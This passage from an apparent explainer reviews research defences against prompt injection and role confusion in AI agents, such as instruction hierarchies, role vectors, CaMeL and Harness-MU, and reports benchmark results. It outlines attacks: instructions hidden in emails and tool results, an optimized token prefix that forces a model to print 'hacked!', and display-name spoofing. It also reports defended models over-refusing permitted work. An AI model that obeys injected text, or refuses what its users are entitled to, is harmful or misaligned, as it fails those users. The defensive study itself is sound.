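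The researchers used the set to train GPT-5-Mini. Across 16 tests, the model respected the ranking 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1% before training. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack it, with a bounty for success. They broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model (about 52, against 33). Adding a second model to check each reply lowered the figure to 7.1%. Training made the model's answers slightly worse overall. They beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The training also makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished one, its success rate gradually climbed.

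This ranking puts all users at the same level. Guo and colleagues told the checking model that when two instructions have the same authority, the later one wins, so Ben could overrule Ana in her own channel by writing after her. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a finer ranking, with a separate level for each user's settings and permissions. Users' messages still share a single level, so someone would have to record the difference in authority between Ana and Ben in the settings.

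In the same training set, the researchers added harmless outside data to 70% of the preference examples where outside data isn't the source of the conflict. They did this so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the presence of outside data alone as a sign of attack.

### Acting on the right part of an email

Dhouib and colleagues studied how defensive training can make a model too wary of tool results. In one task, a user told the agent to change a password without further help. The model without this training fetched the verification code from the available tools and finished the task. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had often punished it for following text in tool results and seldom rewarded it for doing so.

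Their method, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. The copy invents small tasks in which a tool result contains a necessary next step, solves them, and then writes injections to hide in the tool results. A second copy, the student, reads either the clean text or the version with the injection. In both cases it learns to predict the same next tokens that the frozen copy predicted from the clean text:

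loss = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *q*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> )

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the frozen copy's probability distribution for token *i* given clean text, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the student's distribution given either the clean or the injected text, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two are. The loss is zero when the student's predictions match the frozen copy's clean-text predictions, with or without an injection.

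The table shows percentage results for Gemma-4-12B. AgentDyn is a newer test in which outside text can also contain instructions that the agent must follow. SecAlign++ is an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer good replies to bad ones.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks solved, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks solved, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
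| None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ lost 16 percentage points of useful work on AgentDyn, while RAISED lost less than two. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the model would probably succeed more often.

It is less clear that RAISED corrects a binding error. The useful step and the injection both arrive in tool results, so the student can't separate them by role tag and must rely on their content. Dhouib and colleagues also note that the student inherits the original model's mistakes. If the original model pays when an honest supplier announces a new bank account, the student learns to pay too, because there is no injection to remove.

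### Labels inside the model

A role tag marks only the edges of a passage. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the signal is likely to fade over a long document, and attackers may be able to copy the tag. They proposed labelling every token instead. A model begins by looking up a vector for each token, and their method adds a second vector for the token's role:

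input = *e*(token) + *s*(role)

Each token has one of four roles: system, user, data or output. The model learns a vector for each role during fine-tuning, and the matching vector is added to each token's representation. The sum has the same form as the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found, but software supplies the label, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Steering by probe, in contrast, depends on reading the model's activations correctly. An attacker who controls only the words of an email can't change the added vector.

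Wu and colleagues reported that these role vectors improved resistance to attack by up to 15.75% on average in one benchmark and up to 18.68% in another. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) later found no consistent gain from the vectors over ordinary delimiters with a written explanation. The results may differ because the two groups used different models and training data.

ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

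(*x*, *y*) → (−*y*, *x*)

The word "pay" therefore has one vector in Ana's request and a different vector of the same length in the supplier's email. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

The separation test placed an unrelated command in either the instruction or the data and checked that the model obeyed it only in the instruction. Compared with delimiters, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injected text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On the second benchmark, the reduction varied widely by model, from less than one point in Llama 2 7B to almost 39 in Qwen3 8B.

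ASIDE marks each token's role in its vector, so an experimenter can change the label without changing any words. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with a command hidden in the data and gave the command's tokens the unrotated vectors that mark instructions. The model then carried out the command almost twice as often. This kind of intervention could show whether role confusion causes injections to succeed. In a model trained with ASIDE, the label clearly affects obedience, but ordinary models receive no such label, so their failures may still have another cause.

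Probes suggest why added role vectors may not be enough. With either method, a classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer. At later layers, its accuracy with added vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while with ASIDE it stayed higher. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) addresses this decline by adding a role vector again at every layer. For an 8-billion-parameter model with three roles, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

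Simple attacks almost never worked against any of the methods compared, so the useful test used an attacker with full access to the model. This attacker puts 100 random tokens in front of the command and adjusts them step by step until the model is likely to print "hacked!". The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. Half of the models learned from examples of good replies, and half from pairs of a good and a bad reply.

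| Model and training | Delimiters | Role vector at the start | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, good replies | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, good replies | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, good replies | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairs | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Repeating the signal helped in all six cases. Kariyappa and Suh report a 1.6- to 9.2-fold improvement over the next best method, though the last row of their table gives only 1.4. In the smallest model, a role vector at the start did worse than delimiters, so labelling every token isn't always an advantage.

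*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the idea with a second learned vector for each role, but none of these designs has a separate label for each person. Kariyappa and Suh put the system's and the user's instructions at the same level. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can choose other categories, so Ana and Ben could in principle each have their own. The model would have to learn these categories in training, which is awkward for a firm that hires someone new every month. The main tests of all three methods used single exchanges, but an agent switches between people, emails and tool results many times in one session.

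### Planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues came closer to the telephone companies' solution with CaMeL, which sends orders and outside text to different models (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). The idea builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises his proposal as one model that has tools but never sees untrusted data, and another that reads untrusted data but has no tools.

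Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. With CaMeL, it would go like this:

1. The planner, a model that sees Ana's request and a list of tools, writes a short program. The program finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never sees the text.
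3. The isolated reader, a model without tools, reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source, the supplier's email, and with the people who may see them.
5. Before it calls the payment tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from Ana or from the firm's own records, the interpreter stops and asks Ana.

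If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail. The isolated reader might still mistake the supplier's words for Ana's, but the worst it can do is return a wrong value. CaMeL therefore limits the damage from role confusion but does not prevent the confusion itself.

Labels have to survive when the program combines values. If the interpreter computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the usual rule is

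sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose only Ana and her manager may see the note about her operation, while the whole team may see the calendar. Only Ana and her manager may read a summary that draws on both, so the interpreter won't send it to Ben. This keeps the data matched to its owner even if the model that wrote the summary can no longer identify where the facts came from.

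On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The average drop of seven percentage points is modest, but it probably comes mainly from tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. If Ana tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier asks in an email, the planner can't set out the steps in advance because they are in the email. Ana is entitled to delegate in this way, so refusing would also be an error. To obey her, the system would have to let the email shape the plan, which would leave the policy as the only protection.

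The policy also has to cover harmful data that contains no instruction. An email that merely states "Our new account number is" followed by a number contains no injected command for a detector to find. CaMeL stops the payment only because someone wrote a rule about where account numbers may come from. If a dishonest supplier instead raises the amount from 4,200 to 42,000 euros and leaves the account unchanged, the payment goes through unless there is also a rule about amounts.

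### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also attaches labels to data and checks them before a tool call. A confidentiality label records who may see a value, and an integrity label records whether an untrusted source influenced it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in the confidentiality guarantee, which tracks values but not decisions based on them. Suppose Ben may not see Ana's leave record, and the assistant books the small meeting room if she is away and the large one if she isn't. The booking contains nothing copied from her record, so it carries no restriction, yet Ben can work out from the room whether Ana is away. A system can close the gap by also restricting whatever the program does after such a decision, but it will then block more harmless actions. The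 gap matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because a model can easily turn text into decisions.

*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes Willison's ban on tools for the model that reads outside text. That model may call tools, but the labels on what it has read limit which calls go through. After reading the supplier's email, the model might still be able to look up the invoice in the firm's records but not pay it. This should allow some tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, as long as somebody has set the limits correctly.

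Developers are still adding to this family. *PACE* (October 2026) ties an agent's permissions to the provenance of its data, and *Conflux* (November 2026) uses "principal contexts" to prevent one party from gaining another's privileges. Both address the weakness that Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler.

### Permission checks for several users

CaMeL protects a user from outsiders. When Ana and Ben share an assistant, the software also has to protect them from each other. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved this job out of the model and tested the result on Muses-Bench, the benchmark for agents with several users. Their harness has four parts:

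| Part | What it does | Uses a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Looks up what each person may see before any model runs | No |
| Mediator | Plans how to treat each request, without changing anyone's rank or permissions | Yes |
| Workers | Answer one person each, without the other users' conversations | Yes |
| Compliance checker | Searches each reply for protected text that its recipient may not see, and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any | No |

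The access-control test again measured privacy (refusing unauthorised users) and utility (serving authorised ones). The researchers compared Harness-MU with one agent that served everybody. The middle privacy column gives the score for the workers' replies before the final check.

| Model | Privacy: one agent | Privacy: before the check | Privacy: after the check | Utility: one agent | Utility: Harness-MU |
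|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% | 93.2% | 100% | 59.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 93.9% | 100% | 69.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 25.7% | 58.9% |

Utility rose substantially once the software specified for each worker whether its user was authorised, because the models refused fewer people who were entitled to an answer. GPT-4.1 nano still failed to answer about 40% of them.

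The perfect privacy scores are less impressive. Giving each person a separate worker hardly changed privacy, so the improvement came from the final check. The check and the benchmark both detect leaks by searching for listed strings, ignoring capitalization. Because the check blocks any reply that contains a listed string, the design guaranteed a score of 100%. Both would treat a reply that paraphrases the secret or spells it backwards as safe. It would be safer to keep protected text out of the prompt of any worker whose user isn't allowed to see it.

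Harness-MU also helped when users' requests conflicted. With it, GPT-4.1 nano met 78.1% of the highest-ranking users' requirements, up from 30.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 97.4%, up from 87.0%. The checker ran the benchmark's own grading rules on each reply and reported to the model which requirement it had missed. This feedback accounts for 6.5 points of GPT-4.1 nano's 47.2-point gain and 4.8 points of DeepSeek's 10.4-point gain, so most of the weaker model's benefit came from the division of work. This fits the earlier single-user control on Muses-Bench, in which only the weaker models gained.

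The guarantee holds as long as the list of permissions is right, each message really comes from the person it is filed under, the list of secrets is complete, and any leak repeats a secret word for word. Harness-MU assumes the first two conditions. If a stranger changes a display name to match the owner's, as happened to the agent Ash, the gatekeeper will apply the owner's permissions to the stranger.

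Fan and colleagues tested replies, not actions, so the results don't show that the harness would stop the assistant from paying Ben's bill with Ana's permission. They also left out the meeting task, which had given the best evidence that models lose track of people. The DeepSeek version used about five times as many tokens as a single agent but finished 11% sooner, because its workers ran in parallel with shorter prompts.

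### Labels that are wrong at entry

All these remedies depend on software labeling each message correctly when it arrives, and some make a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give text in a privileged role more influence, both from deliberate training and from ordinary conversations in which system messages are nearly always obeyed. If a harness labels the supplier's email as Ana's message, a model with better hierarchy training should be more likely to follow it. The ASIDE intervention showed the same effect on a small scale, with a wrong label almost doubling obedience.

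CaMeL would fail in the same situation. The planner would treat the email as Ana's request and write a program to carry it out, and the interpreter would label the account number as hers. Such mistakes happen in real products, as with the Claude Code webhook bug that treated automatic messages as keyboard input. An engineer can find and fix a message recorded under the wrong source by inspecting the record, which is much harder to do with a confusion inside the model.

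A role label can also be correct but too broad to distinguish between users. A planner that accepts instructions from "the user" will plan a payment whether Ana or Ben requests it, unless the harness adds the sender's identity to both the label and the credential it presents to the bank.

For Ana's office, the remedies match the five pairings as follows:

| Pairing | Remedy | What has to be right first | What it leaves open |
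|---|---|---|---|
| Words and speaker | A verified name that stays attached to each message; a separate worker for each person | The harness records who wrote what | A model that summarises a group chat can still swap two people's views |
| Text and authority | Hierarchy training and role vectors make the error rarer; a plan written before reading limits the damage | The supplier's email enters as outside text | Tasks in which Ana wants the assistant to do what the email asks |
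| Data and owner | Labels for permitted readers; the owner's name on every stored record | Someone assigned the correct owner and readers when the data arrived | Paraphrased secrets that a string check misses, and facts that an action reveals |
| Permission and principal | A check outside the model before each tool call, with a credential that names the person and the agent | Verified identity and a narrow permission | A permitted payment with a false amount |
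| Act and doer | Separate log fields for the person who asked, the agent that acted and the account it used | The model can't edit the log | Whether the person wanted that result; none of the benchmarks above measures this pairing |
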